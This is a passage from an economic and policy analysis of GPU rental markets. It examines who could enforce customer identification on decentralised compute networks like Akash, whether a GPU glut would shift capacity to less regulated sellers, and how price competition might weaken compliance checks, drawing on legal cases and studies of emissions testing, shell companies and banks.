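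Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* adds that a signed report is useful only if customers know what it should contain. Chutes, which runs AI models on a Bittensor subnet, has therefore published the source code for its security software. It is still working on a way for customers to confirm that this code produces exactly the software running on the machine.

Even a correct attestation report may not be enough reason to trust a machine that a stranger keeps at home. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that trusted execution environments (TEEs) and attestation are brittle against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware, and says that researchers built equipment to do so in 2025. Guards at a data centre make such an attack harder, but a network open to anyone cannot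 assume that its hosts have guards, and the host may be the attacker.

### Who could check the customers

Blockchain software cannot check whether a passport is genuine, so a person or company would have to do it. A government could assign that duty to the developers, the company that runs the main website, the token holders who vote on the rules, or the hosts. Cryptocurrency law provides some evidence about how each option would work.

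Developers can cite *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a November 2024 federal appeals court ruling about Tornado Cash. This software mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace the payments. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued, and the court ruled in their favour.

The case was decided under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. The Tornado Cash programs at issue were immutable, meaning their developers had permanently given up the power to change them. The court held that they were not property under the act because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

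The 2021 cloud order and the 2024 proposal rely on the same act, but the Tornado Cash ruling gives token networks only limited protection. The ruling concerned programs that nobody could alter, whereas Akash's token holders voted by 99.7% to replace its payment system in March 2026, and the change took effect within three weeks of the start of voting. Akash also depends on physical machines that somebody owns and can unplug, while Tornado Cash could operate without any particular person's equipment. Finally, a customer identification rule would impose duties on people rather than treat a program as blocked property.

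The ruling didn't settle the developers' personal liability either. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Before the trial, prosecutors had dropped the claim that Storm failed to register the business and relied instead on the charge of knowingly transmitting criminal funds. The conviction is therefore weak support for requiring people to identify customers merely because they wrote marketplace software.

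US money-transmission rules distinguish between supplying software and providing a service. A money transmitter, broadly, accepts money or a substitute for it from one person and passes it to another. It must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and run an anti-money-laundering program. FinCEN said in May 2019 guidance that someone who only supplies software for anonymous payments is not a transmitter, but someone who uses the software to move other people's money is. A website that lets buyers and sellers find each other but leaves them to settle elsewhere is also outside the definition.

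These rules might not make a GPU marketplace check its renters, because they exempt companies that handle money only as part of providing another service. But the same approach could work in a cloud rule. Whoever opens the customer's account and takes the payment would do the check, even if blockchain software then chose the host.

On Akash, that would usually be easy to apply. Its main website, the Console, asks for an email address or an existing online login and takes card payments. Card users account for over 85% of spending through the Console, according to Akash Network's *Console Split*. Overclock Labs is also easy to identify. Its *Akash Homenode Terms of Service* (2026) are a contract between the company and people who rent out gaming GPUs from home. The terms require each host's name, email address and wallet address, and bar people in several sanctioned places, though China is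 not among those named.

But renters can bypass the website. In May 2026 Akash moved its wallet users to a separate program called Console Air. Beauchamp explains in *Introducing Console Air* that they can run it on their own computers and sign every transaction themselves. Akash Network promises "no gatekeeping layer" between these users and the blockchain. A rule for the Console would cover most of the spending that passes through it, but a renter trying to avoid the check could switch to Console Air and reach the same hosts.

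Tornado Cash's main website went offline after the 2022 sanctions and use fell sharply, but people with enough technical knowledge could still reach the underlying programs. A similar rule for GPU gateways would probably deter casual misuse, while determined customers could still use less convenient routes.

Rules for gateways can also be politically fragile. In December 2024 the Internal Revenue Service issued a rule requiring companies that run websites for decentralised cryptocurrency trading to report their customers' sales, much as stockbrokers do. It needed an identifiable party in a largely automated system and chose the company closest to the customer. Congress overturned the rule before it took effect, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025.

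Token holders are a harder point of control, although courts have been willing to treat them as a group. The closest precedent involves Ooki DAO, whose token holders governed software for trading with borrowed money. (A DAO is an organisation whose members usually vote with tokens.) The Commodity Futures Trading Commission accused it of, among other things, operating illegally and having no customer identification program. In June 2023 a federal court in California held that the DAO was a "person" under commodities law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down.

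Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so the judge never heard a full defence. In November 2024 another California judge allowed a lawsuit to continue against Lido DAO on the theory that it was a general partnership, whose members can be liable for its debts. These cases would help a government penalise an organised group, but they would help less in getting thousands of scattered token holders to inspect a renter's identity documents. It would be more practical to make an identifiable group change the software so that it accepts orders only from verified customers.

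Token holders' influence in practice also varies. The Block reported in October 2025 that Osuri had announced plans to replace Akash's blockchain, with Solana a strong contender. The network's formal rules may depend on votes, but its founder can still set much of the agenda. A regulator would have good reason to look at who prepares the proposals and who controls the money to carry them out.

The remaining candidates are the hosts, who own the machines and can refuse a job or disconnect it. There are 58 active hosts on average, few enough for a regulator to contact. American hosts might already fit the 2024 proposal's definition of a provider, while the November rule leaves it unclear whether many hosts' machines could count as "linked data centers". But each host would need a way to learn the renter's name, and Akash's standard order doesn't provide one. Without it, a host under a strict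 duty could only be safe by refusing orders from unknown wallets.

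## Whether a glut would move GPUs to less regulated sellers

Marketplaces and token networks have few data-centre GPUs in late 2026, mainly because owners can earn more by renting to large customers. In a glut, many owners would lose that option and might list their machines wherever they could find renters. How much capacity moved would depend on what owners could earn on these marketplaces and networks, and on whether renters would still use small sellers once the large clouds were cheap too.

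### Rents in late 2026

GPUs are still expensive to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices for 28 November. The B300 is a newer version of the B200 with more memory.

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Change in a week |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

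The H200 costs more than twice as much as the H100, although it is no faster. Part of the reason may be that it has 141 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 has 80. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on a server of eight H200s but not on one of eight H100s.

Price indexes often disagree because they measure different things. EconoTimes reported that completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers. Large customers negotiate privately and seldom pay the advertised price. SemiAnalysis says providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods while the share of machines in use rises and falls. The first sign of a glut might therefore be idle machines rather than lower advertised prices.

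The product also varies. SemiAnalysis notes that Amazon's customers typically pay extra for the same GPU if it comes with cluster-management software. Automated price lists can also be wrong. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed three very different chips on Runpod, including a version of the H200, at exactly $0.50 an hour, which looks like a placeholder rather than a real price.

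The indexes agree that rents have risen. SemiAnalysis' price for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Ornn, which tracks completed rentals, recorded a rise in the B200's price from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December, while SemiAnalysis found a smaller one, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

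The market began to cool in late November. SpaceX, which rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google, had been charging $15 to $15.50 an hour for small clusters of Blackwell chips. It cut the price to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers pay, according to Parekh. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

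Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that small clusters without fast connections are getting cheaper, while customers who want at least 1,024 well-connected GPUs still can't find enough even at a premium, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Musk sells large-cluster capacity, so he has an interest in describing it as scarce. If he is right, the capacity getting cheaper is the kind that marketplaces already offer.

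### What would have to change

Rents are far above what owners need to recover their costs. At Ornn's price, a cloud company earns back the cost of a B200 in about nine months, according to 中财网. A company that expected to rent the chip out for four years could charge about a fifth of the current rent and still recover the purchase price, but not the running costs.

A glut would probably need both a surge in supply and a slowdown in demand. Parekh cites a June forecast from JPMorgan that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. The 2027 shipments would equal 88% of the previous two years' combined total, and newer chips generally do more work per hour. The November export rule could add to supply in some places as operators lose Chinese tenants and suppliers redirect chips to the United States.

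However, chips can't be rented out until they are installed. 中财网 raises the possibility that manufacturers will supply chips faster than data centres can install them. Unsold servers would then pile up while GPU-hours stayed scarce. This would hurt Nvidia but do little for marketplaces, unless small hosts with spare space and power bought the servers cheaply.

Demand is harder to judge. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that businesses are using much more AI, but that growth in their spending has slowed sharply because the price of each unit of text a model processes has fallen. That growth is slowing fastest among the heaviest users. If AI companies earned less than they expected, they might give up GPUs they had been holding. In early 2026, however, the large laboratories were still renewing their leases on older H100s and H200s, which kept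 other renters from getting those chips, according to SemiAnalysis.

One such decision can release a large amount of computing power. Anthropic's 50,000 H200s, for example, together have about 66 times the processing performance at which the November rule applies. SpaceX is looking for new tenants for them, at about $5 an hour from early 2027.

### The owner's choice

An owner who has already bought a GPU cannot undo the purchase, so its price should not affect what they do next. Renting the chip out for anything above its running cost is better than leaving it idle, but the running cost depends on which bills the owner can still avoid.

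Rent and electricity for a server of eight H100s in a rented data centre cost about $0.47 per GPU-hour when the GPUs are working. Nvidia rates its own version of the server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU. The property company CBRE put average US data-centre rents at about $184 per kilowatt per month in late 2024, which works out at $0.32 per GPU-hour. Electricity at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to what US industrial customers pay, adds about $0.15, including 30% extra for cooling.

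Suppose the owner lists the server on a marketplace that keeps 25% of the rent, as Vast.ai does. If *p* is the listed price and *u* is the share of hours that customers rent the GPU, the owner's profit per hour is:

*u* × (0.75*p* − 0.15) − 0.32

If a large cloud company leases the server for a year at a price *b* and pays for every hour, the profit is *b* − 0.47. The table compares the two. The first column uses the November price, the 59% occupancy that Akash reported for its H100s, and SemiAnalysis' one-year price from March. The second is for a hypothetical slump in which rents fall to $1.20, occupancy halves to about 30%, and a large cloud would pay $0.90.

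| What the owner does | Late 2026 | Slump |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lists the GPU on a marketplace | +$0.90 | −$0.10 |
| Leases it to a large cloud | +$1.88 | +$0.43 |
| Leaves it idle but keeps paying for space | −$0.32 | −$0.32 |
| Switches it off and gives up the space | $0 | $0 |

The bulk lease is better in both cases. In general, the marketplace is better only if:

*u* > (*b* − 0.15) ÷ (0.75*p* − 0.15)

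At late-2026 prices, a host would need occupancy above 107% to earn more on the marketplace, which is impossible. With a 25% fee, a host cannot earn more there whenever the bulk price is above three-quarters of the listed price. If the cloud's offer fell to $0.50 in the slump, however, the host would earn more on the marketplace at any occupancy above 47%.

A cloud company might also make no offer. If it has thousands of idle GPUs, it has no reason to lease anyone else's, and even when demand is strong it may not want only eight. The owner then has to list the machine on the marketplace or leave it idle. An owner with two years left on a contract for data-centre space should list it, because losing 10 cents an hour is better than losing 32. They should accept any price above $0.20, which covers the electricity and the marketplace's fee. An owner who can leave the data centre should do so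 unless the price is above about $1.60 at 30% occupancy.

The owner's remaining option is to sell. A GPU that earns $0.90 an hour would bring in about $24,000 over three years if nothing changed, so the owner should want roughly that much for it, less an allowance for risk. In the slump, they should accept almost any offer. A sale would leave the chip on the market and pass the same decision to someone else, probably someone with lower costs. A buyer with an unused room, paying household rates of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and no rent for the space, would make about 20 cents an hour on the GPU that loses money in the data centre. Low prices may therefore shift some chips towards the smallest hosts, who are the hardest to regulate. The shift would have practical limits, since eight H100s are loud and draw more power than most household circuits can supply.

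A large owner has less reason to use a marketplace. Fifty thousand H200s would be two and a half times Runpod's fleet in November 2025, so listing them all would push down the price and leave most of them unrented. Lenders also like long contracts because they can count on the income.

Some owners give up a lot of money for that certainty. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated that contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half as much as contracts of three to six months. An H100 rented on a marketplace at half the listed price would earn more than one on the long contract if it were occupied 64% of the time. During the current shortage, an owner willing to take risks might therefore earn more on a marketplace than by signing for five years. In a glut this advantage could disappear, because renters of small numbers of GPUs would no longer pay a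 premium like the one SpaceX's price cuts removed.

Tenants who have reserved too much capacity are probably the most likely to resell it through informal channels. They owe the rent whether or not they use the machines, and they often have no sales department or customer checks. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say AI start-ups are already doing this.

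### H100 rents from 2023 to 2025

The price of renting an H100 has already fallen once. During the shortage of 2023, renters could pay about $8 an hour. In October 2024 Eugene Cheah, a co-founder of the AI company Featherless, wrote in the newsletter *Latent Space* that seven resale markets were offering H100s for less than $2. Start-ups had reserved H100s for long periods, found that they needed fewer, and resold the unused time. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, March 2025) reported that the exuberance in the rental market had "cooled off".

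Some capacity therefore moved to resellers as rents fell, which fits the owner's calculation. But the larger sellers competed for the same customers. According to SemiAnalysis, neoclouds cut prices to keep their machines busy, and Amazon reduced its on-demand price for H100 servers by 44% in June 2025.

There is no reliable figure for the share that reached marketplaces, but it was probably small. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024. Runpod's fleet of just over 20,000 GPUs, many of them less powerful, equals about 4% of that. Private subletting leaves no public record, so it could have been larger.

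This episode is also only a partial test, because even at the low point of $1.70, the rent was more than three times the running cost in the example above. Few owners had to choose between renting through a marketplace and leaving a machine idle, and demand recovered within months.

### Ethereum's idle mining GPUs

A much more sudden surplus appeared in September 2022. Until then, people mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum by using GPUs to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. On 15 September the network switched to a system that doesn't need these guesses, so GPUs could no longer mine Ethereum.

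Miners had been making roughly 900 trillion guesses a second. Nvidia's RTX 3070, a typical gaming card of the time, made about 60 million, so the mining capacity equalled about 15 million of these cards. Some of that capacity, though, came from specialised machines that can only mine.

Many miners first tried other coins. The computing power behind Ethereum Classic, the most obvious alternative, jumped to about a third of Ethereum's former level, then fell back because there was too little money to share among so many miners. Others sold their cards to gamers or switched them off. A few companies moved into AI, including HIVE, a Canadian miner that began offering some of its GPUs for AI work. CoreWeave, which had started as an Ethereum miner, had already turned to cloud computing. It was the most successful convert from mining and is now one of the largest neoclouds, with shareholders and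 published accounts that make it easy for regulators to find.

Marketplaces took some of the rest, but nobody seems to have counted how much. Salad, which had paid gamers to mine on their idle computers, turned to other kinds of computing. The 60,000 GPUs now active on Salad each day certainly did not all come from Ethereum miners, but even if they had, they would be only 0.4% of the 15 million.

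Most mining equipment was poorly suited to AI. The cards often had only 8 gigabytes of memory, and miners plugged many of them into cheap computers through very slow connections, because mining requires almost no data. An idle H100 in a data centre would have none of these problems. The timing was also bad, as OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. So the lack of a large move to marketplaces that year is only weak evidence about what owners of AI chips would do.

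### China's underused data centres

China had a surplus of AI data centres. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many by investors with no computing experience. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* that, by Chinese media estimates, up to 80% of the new capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from roughly $4.25 to $1.80 per GPU-hour.

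Much of the capacity did not suit customers. Developers had built many of the centres in remote provinces, where electricity is cheap but the distance slows responses to users in the big cities. Some centres had mixtures of chips that did not work well together. Chinese AI companies kept renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia while these buildings stood half empty.

Some owners tried to sell their chips or pass their capacity on through brokers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese officials had responded to the surplus by planning a national network, with the state telecoms companies, to pool and sell unused computing power from data centres running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. It is unknown how much of the idle hardware reached independent marketplaces. The case shows that a government can direct surplus capacity into official channels, but China has far more control over its data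 centres than the United States has over a global market.

### What renters can do with scattered GPUs

Extra GPUs at small sellers would matter only if the people the rules are meant to catch could use them. Many jobs need only one server, or several that don't need to communicate with each other. These jobs include running a trained model, generating images, producing training data for another model and fine-tuning a mid-sized model.

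Part of training modern models also works this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the developer uses the successes and failures to improve it. The attempts use much of the computing power and can run on separate machines. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). GPUs contributed from around the world had generated its attempts and sent them over the internet to the machines that updated the model.

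The first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is harder to spread out. The GPUs usually all work on the same model and combine their results after every step, perhaps every few seconds. For a model with 72 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, those results come to 144 gigabytes. GPUs inside one server can exchange that much in well under a second, but uploading it at 100 megabits per second would take more than three hours.

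Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of GPUs trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. Other methods send only the most important changes, in compressed form. If these reduced the data a hundredfold, the three-hour upload would take about two minutes. A group that trained for 20 minutes between exchanges would then spend less than a tenth of its time waiting.

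Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest model trained this way, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Anyone with suitable machines could take part, and a Bittensor subnet coordinated and paid the participants. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the standard estimate of six per parameter per token, which is roughly a seventh as many as DeepSeek's V3 took. The same training would take about 330,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed and would cost just under $1 million at November's price.

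The participants' machines still have to be powerful. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so each group holding a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.15 terabytes. Eight B200s have enough memory for this, but eight H100s don't. Other researchers are trying to split a single copy among machines with slow connections, which would let smaller hosts take part.

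Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest ordinary runs. The computing used by the internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for ordinary runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years.

The two trends probably won't both continue, because the small sellers would run out of GPUs. Covenant-72B used 330,000 GPU-hours, and two years of 20-fold annual growth would lead to a training run of about 130 million. That would occupy 15,000 H100s for a year, more than Runpod's total revenue in October would pay for. A glut could raise this limit, but it would have to raise it enormously before anyone could train a frontier model on marketplace machines. Models well below the frontier may be enough, though, for some of the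 dangerous uses that worry governments.

### Many sellers, one customer

Under both the 2024 proposal and the November rule, nobody would add up what one customer rents from different sellers. Someone who rents 2,000 GPUs from one company is among its largest customers and will probably deal with a salesperson, but if the same person rents 100 from each of 20 companies, they look to each one like a medium-sized start-up.

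A regulator could add up a customer's rentals across sellers if the sellers had to report them and the customer used the same name with each. If the customer rented through several companies, the regulator would also need to know who owned each company.

Honest customers also use several sellers to get a better price, find enough machines, or avoid depending on one supplier. Treating every such customer as suspicious would produce many false alarms, and a seller who asked customers to list their other suppliers would be requesting commercially sensitive information.

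During the shortage, GPUs were hard to find, which discouraged customers from splitting their rentals among suppliers in this way. A customer who wanted 20 suppliers would have had to approach many more. Waiting lists and negotiations also gave sellers time to ask questions. In a glut, most sellers could start a rental the same day.

Splitting work among several sellers would still be expensive, because the customer would lose discounts for large orders, pay to move data between sites and need engineers to handle different kinds of machines. Someone with a legitimate project would usually prefer one large cluster. But a customer that large clouds would refuse may not have that choice, and lower rents would leave more money to cover the extra costs.

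### Cheap capacity at the large clouds

A glut would also make large, easily identified clouds cheaper, which might draw renters away from small sellers. Many people use marketplaces because they can't get what they want elsewhere. In the shortage of early 2026, some of the largest neoclouds stopped selling single servers, according to SemiAnalysis, so anyone who needed only eight GPUs had to look for a smaller company. If those neoclouds had thousands of idle machines, they would probably sell single servers again.

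Lower prices would also make the marketplaces' discounts less valuable. If a large cloud charges $7 per GPU-hour and a marketplace is 30% cheaper, someone renting eight GPUs for 48 hours saves about $806. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the same discount saves about $173. A single failed job could cost more than that, and many customers would pay the difference for reliable machines and technical support.

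Business customers already rent mainly from hyperscalers and CoreWeave and rarely from small neoclouds, according to SemiAnalysis ratings described in Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. Large clouds can also survive low prices for longer, because they can cover losses on GPUs with profits from storage, databases or advertising.

Hosts, meanwhile, would lose money in the slump described above. Those with no contract for space would do better to switch off, and the subsidies that some token networks pay would shrink as more machines joined. Brokers and platforms generally own no GPUs and avoid the risk that rents will fall, according to SemiAnalysis. But Vast.ai's 25% fee would drop from about 44 cents per listed GPU-hour (at late-2026 prices and 59% occupancy) to 9 cents in the slump, so it would need nearly five times as many GPUs on its site to earn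 the same income.

This is a good argument against expecting small sellers to take over much of the market. It is less reassuring about the customers the rules are meant to catch, because most of the renters who left for large clouds would be those with no reason to avoid checks. Someone avoiding checks needs free GPUs at small sellers, and the number of free GPUs can rise even as the sellers shrink. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 data-centre GPUs and 90% are in use, leaving 100 free. If a glut drove away 300 of the GPUs and cut occupancy to 50%, the marketplace would be smaller but would have 350 free.

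Price cuts by large clouds also wouldn't stop their own tenants from subletting. A start-up that had reserved 2,000 GPUs until 2029 would still owe the rent, and it might recover some of the money by renting the GPUs to somebody else through its own account, which the cloud had already checked.

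## Whether price competition would weaken customer checks

Falling rents could also affect sellers that customer-check rules do cover. Checks take staff time and can lose sales to rivals that ask fewer questions, because some customers would rather switch cloud companies than disclose who owns their business. If a customer turns out to be a hacker, the victims suffer most of the harm, while the seller keeps the rent. Sellers therefore have a financial incentive to check less carefully than the public would want, and that incentive could grow when many of them have idle machines.

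US GPU clouds do not yet have a general duty to identify their customers. Until they do, price competition in a slump would mainly threaten the checks they make by choice or to comply with sanctions and export controls.

### The cost of a check

A seller interested only in money would check a customer if:

*c* + *q* × *m* < *p* × *F*

On the left, *c* is the cost of the check, *q* is the chance that the check drives the customer away, and *m* is the profit the customer would bring in. On the right, *p* is the chance that the authorities catch a seller that skips the check, and *F* is the penalty.

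The 2024 proposal contains a detailed estimate of *c*. BIS assumed that an operations manager would need 20 minutes for each new foreign customer. At $118 an hour including overheads, that comes to $39, according to the cost tables in the Federal Register (2024). The tables also include costs that don't rise with each customer. These are the estimates for one company:

| Task | Low | High | How often |
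|---|---:|---:|---|
| Learning about the rule | $1,806 | $1,806 | Once |
| Writing the identification program | $9,440 | $9,440 | Once |
| Checking 100 to 1,000 new foreign customers | $3,894 | $38,940 | Yearly |
| Updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 | Yearly |
| Certifying it to the government | $1,729 | $3,617 | Yearly |
| Explaining the rule to foreign resellers | $15,730 | $15,730 | Once |
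| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $4,084 | $11,000 | Yearly |

Updating and certifying the program would cost at least $6,601 a year. A company with 10 new foreign customers a year would pay about $699 per customer, while one with 10,000 might pay only $40, not counting first-year costs or resellers.

BIS estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because nobody knew how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure assumes that 20 companies each check 100 new customers, and the high figure assumes that 1,837 companies each check 1,000. Neither figure includes lost sales or what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs.

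The $39 is only an average. The payments company Stripe charges about $1.50 to compare an identity document with a photo of the customer, a check that may be enough for an individual. Tracing a company's owners through three countries could take ten hours, or $1,180 at BIS's hourly rate.

Customer checks cost little compared with what GPUs earn. If SpaceX re-let Anthropic's 50,000 H200s to 6,250 customers, eight to each, checking them all would cost about $243,000 on BIS's estimate. At the $5 per GPU-hour SpaceX hopes to get, the chips would earn that in less than an hour.

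### A $50 customer and a $500,000 customer

When a check drives a customer away, a seller with a waiting list loses almost nothing because the next customer rents the GPUs, but a seller with idle machines loses nearly the whole rent. In the slump described earlier, with rents at $1.20 and electricity at 15 cents, each dollar of lost sales would reduce that seller's profit by about 87.5 cents.

The table applies this to two new customers. It assumes that a check would drive away 10% of customers in a glut and that the fine is the 2024 proposal's maximum ($250,000, or twice the sale if that is more).

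| | Customer spending $50 | Customer spending $500,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost of the check | $39 | $39 |
| Expected lost profit in a shortage | $0 | $0 |
| Expected lost profit in a glut | $4 | $43,750 |
| Maximum fine | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Checking pays in a shortage if the chance of a fine is above | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 25,600 |
| Checking pays in a glut if the chance of a fine is above | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 23 |

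The glut hardly changes the decision about the small customer, because the check was already expensive, at 78% of what the customer spends, and remains so. For the large customer, the chance of a fine must be more than a thousand times higher in a glut than without one to make checking worthwhile. Sellers are therefore pushed to skip checks on small accounts mainly by the cost of the check, and on large accounts by the fear of losing the sale. Spending $1,180 to trace a large customer's owners would make little difference to this.

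Actual fines are often far below the maximum, so deterring sellers would often require higher odds than these, which look easy for a regulator to achieve. In 2020 Amazon paid the Treasury $134,523 over about $269,000 of sales that its sanctions screening had missed, although the legal maximum was more than $1 billion. The Treasury set the fine at half the value of the sales, partly because Amazon had reported the problem itself. At that rate, the fine for the $50 customer would be $25, so a seller would save money by skipping a $39 check even if it were certain to be caught. For the $500,000 customer in a glut, the chance of a fine would have to be above one in six to make skipping the check unprofitable.

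On the other hand, one inspection can uncover many missing checks. A seller that skipped 1,000 checks would save $39,000 and could in theory face $250 million in fines. Under an identification rule, the inspector would only have to prove that the seller had failed to verify its customers, not that any of them were dangerous. Catching a breach of the November export rule is harder, because officials have to establish who was really using the chips.

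A seller can also refuse the customer. According to *Debanked* (2024), from the free-market think tank IEA, British banks close the accounts of customers who look risky if investigating them would cost more than their business is worth, although most of these customers are innocent. A GPU cloud could do the same by turning away all small customers from certain countries. This would protect the seller from fines, but a student in Vietnam who wanted to spend $50 would have to rent from someone else, perhaps a marketplace that does no checks.

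### Car inspections in New York

The best evidence that competition can make private checks more lenient comes from car emissions testing. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests, and many also do repairs. Drivers want their cars to pass, but when a garage passes a car that should fail, other people breathe the pollution. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010.

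Each additional rival garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that means roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. The estimate rose to 0.09 points after the researchers allowed for each car's age, model and mileage and the garage's neighbourhood.

Several other results suggest that competition was the cause. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and was close to zero in newer ones. It also disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around. New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

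Garages had a reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. State audits of the garages did not remove this incentive. In 2010 officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, with at least one at every garage, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

The main difference from GPU rental is that New York fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. A GPU seller with idle machines can cut its price first and keep its checks. Honest renters also have less reason than drivers to want leniency, because every driver benefits from a guaranteed pass, while a university that has to send in a registration certificate loses only a little time. But once prices fall close to running costs, a new seller may have little to offer besides convenience.

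A study of carmakers described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* similarly found that fiercer competition went with more cheating. It used emissions data gathered outside the laboratory, where Volkswagen's software could not detect a test. Carmakers set their own prices, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on fixed prices.

### Asking for an anonymous company

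Company-formation agents' customer checks are closer to cloud KYC. These agents set up companies for clients, and international standards require them to identify those clients. To test whether agents do this, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially (*Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, 2015). According to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the wider project sent 7,456 emails under 21 false identities to 3,771 agents in 180 countries. The researchers varied the emails at random to see how agents responded to different customers and offers.

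In 48% of the replies, agents did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Some of the emails included an offer to pay extra for confidentiality. Outside the United States, 14.2% of agents who received this offer asked for full documents, compared with 18.9% of those who received the ordinary request. The share willing to act without any documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%. The offer seems to have led some agents to ask for fewer documents without increasing the share who asked for none.

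Agents in tax havens were much stricter than those in rich countries. Zimmerman reports that an untraceable company was three times as hard to obtain in tax havens, and that compliance was highest where governments regulated and audited the agents. Tax havens presumably have plenty of agents competing for foreign business, so competition doesn't always stop them from following a rule. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports the same contrast among 1,639 firms in 176 countries.

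Only about ten of more than 1,700 US agents asked for proper identification. US law at the time generally did not require them to, so they are a fair comparison for today's GPU clouds. Mentioning international standards made little difference. When an email mentioned that the US tax authority enforced disclosure rules, the share of agents willing to act without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

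The experiment can't show what effect competition has, because it did not vary how many rivals an agent had. But it does show that a few careful sellers achieve little when customers can shop around. BYU News reports that a customer would have to contact fewer than four agents on average to find one that made anonymity easy. The same arithmetic applies to renting a single GPU server. If half of sellers skipped checks, a customer choosing at random would need two attempts on average, and if only a quarter did, four. Someone who needs 2,000 connected GPUs has far fewer sellers to try.

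### Banks under pressure

Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, but staff have considerable discretion over what counts as suspicious. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) compared the number of these reports across US counties. Counties where a few banks dominated produced fewer reports. A typical increase in concentration was associated with about 11% to 16% fewer reports, and some of the paper's estimates are higher. Banks with lower profits or less capital filed more reports, but only by a few per cent.

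Gao and colleagues argue that struggling banks file more suspicious activity reports because they relax their standards and attract so many criminals that even lax staff report more. This is an inference, because more reports could also mean stricter banks and the researchers could not observe the standards directly. Two findings give it some support. Banks that filed more reports were more likely to be penalised later, which would be odd if they were only being cautious. Banks that received a windfall from shale gas in other states filed fewer reports, which suggests that the extra money changed their behaviour.

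Agca, Slutzky and Zeume found in *The Weight of Compliance* that when the government enforced anti-money-laundering rules more strictly, costs rose most for small banks, which shrank while large banks grew. An earlier version, *AML Enforcement, Banks, and the Real Economy* (2024), cites estimates that small banks spend up to ten times as much on compliance, relative to their size, as large banks. This is encouraging for a cloud rule in one respect, because strict enforcement might move business to large sellers that regulators can watch easily. But enforcement would have to reach small sellers too, or they would gain customers by avoiding the cost.

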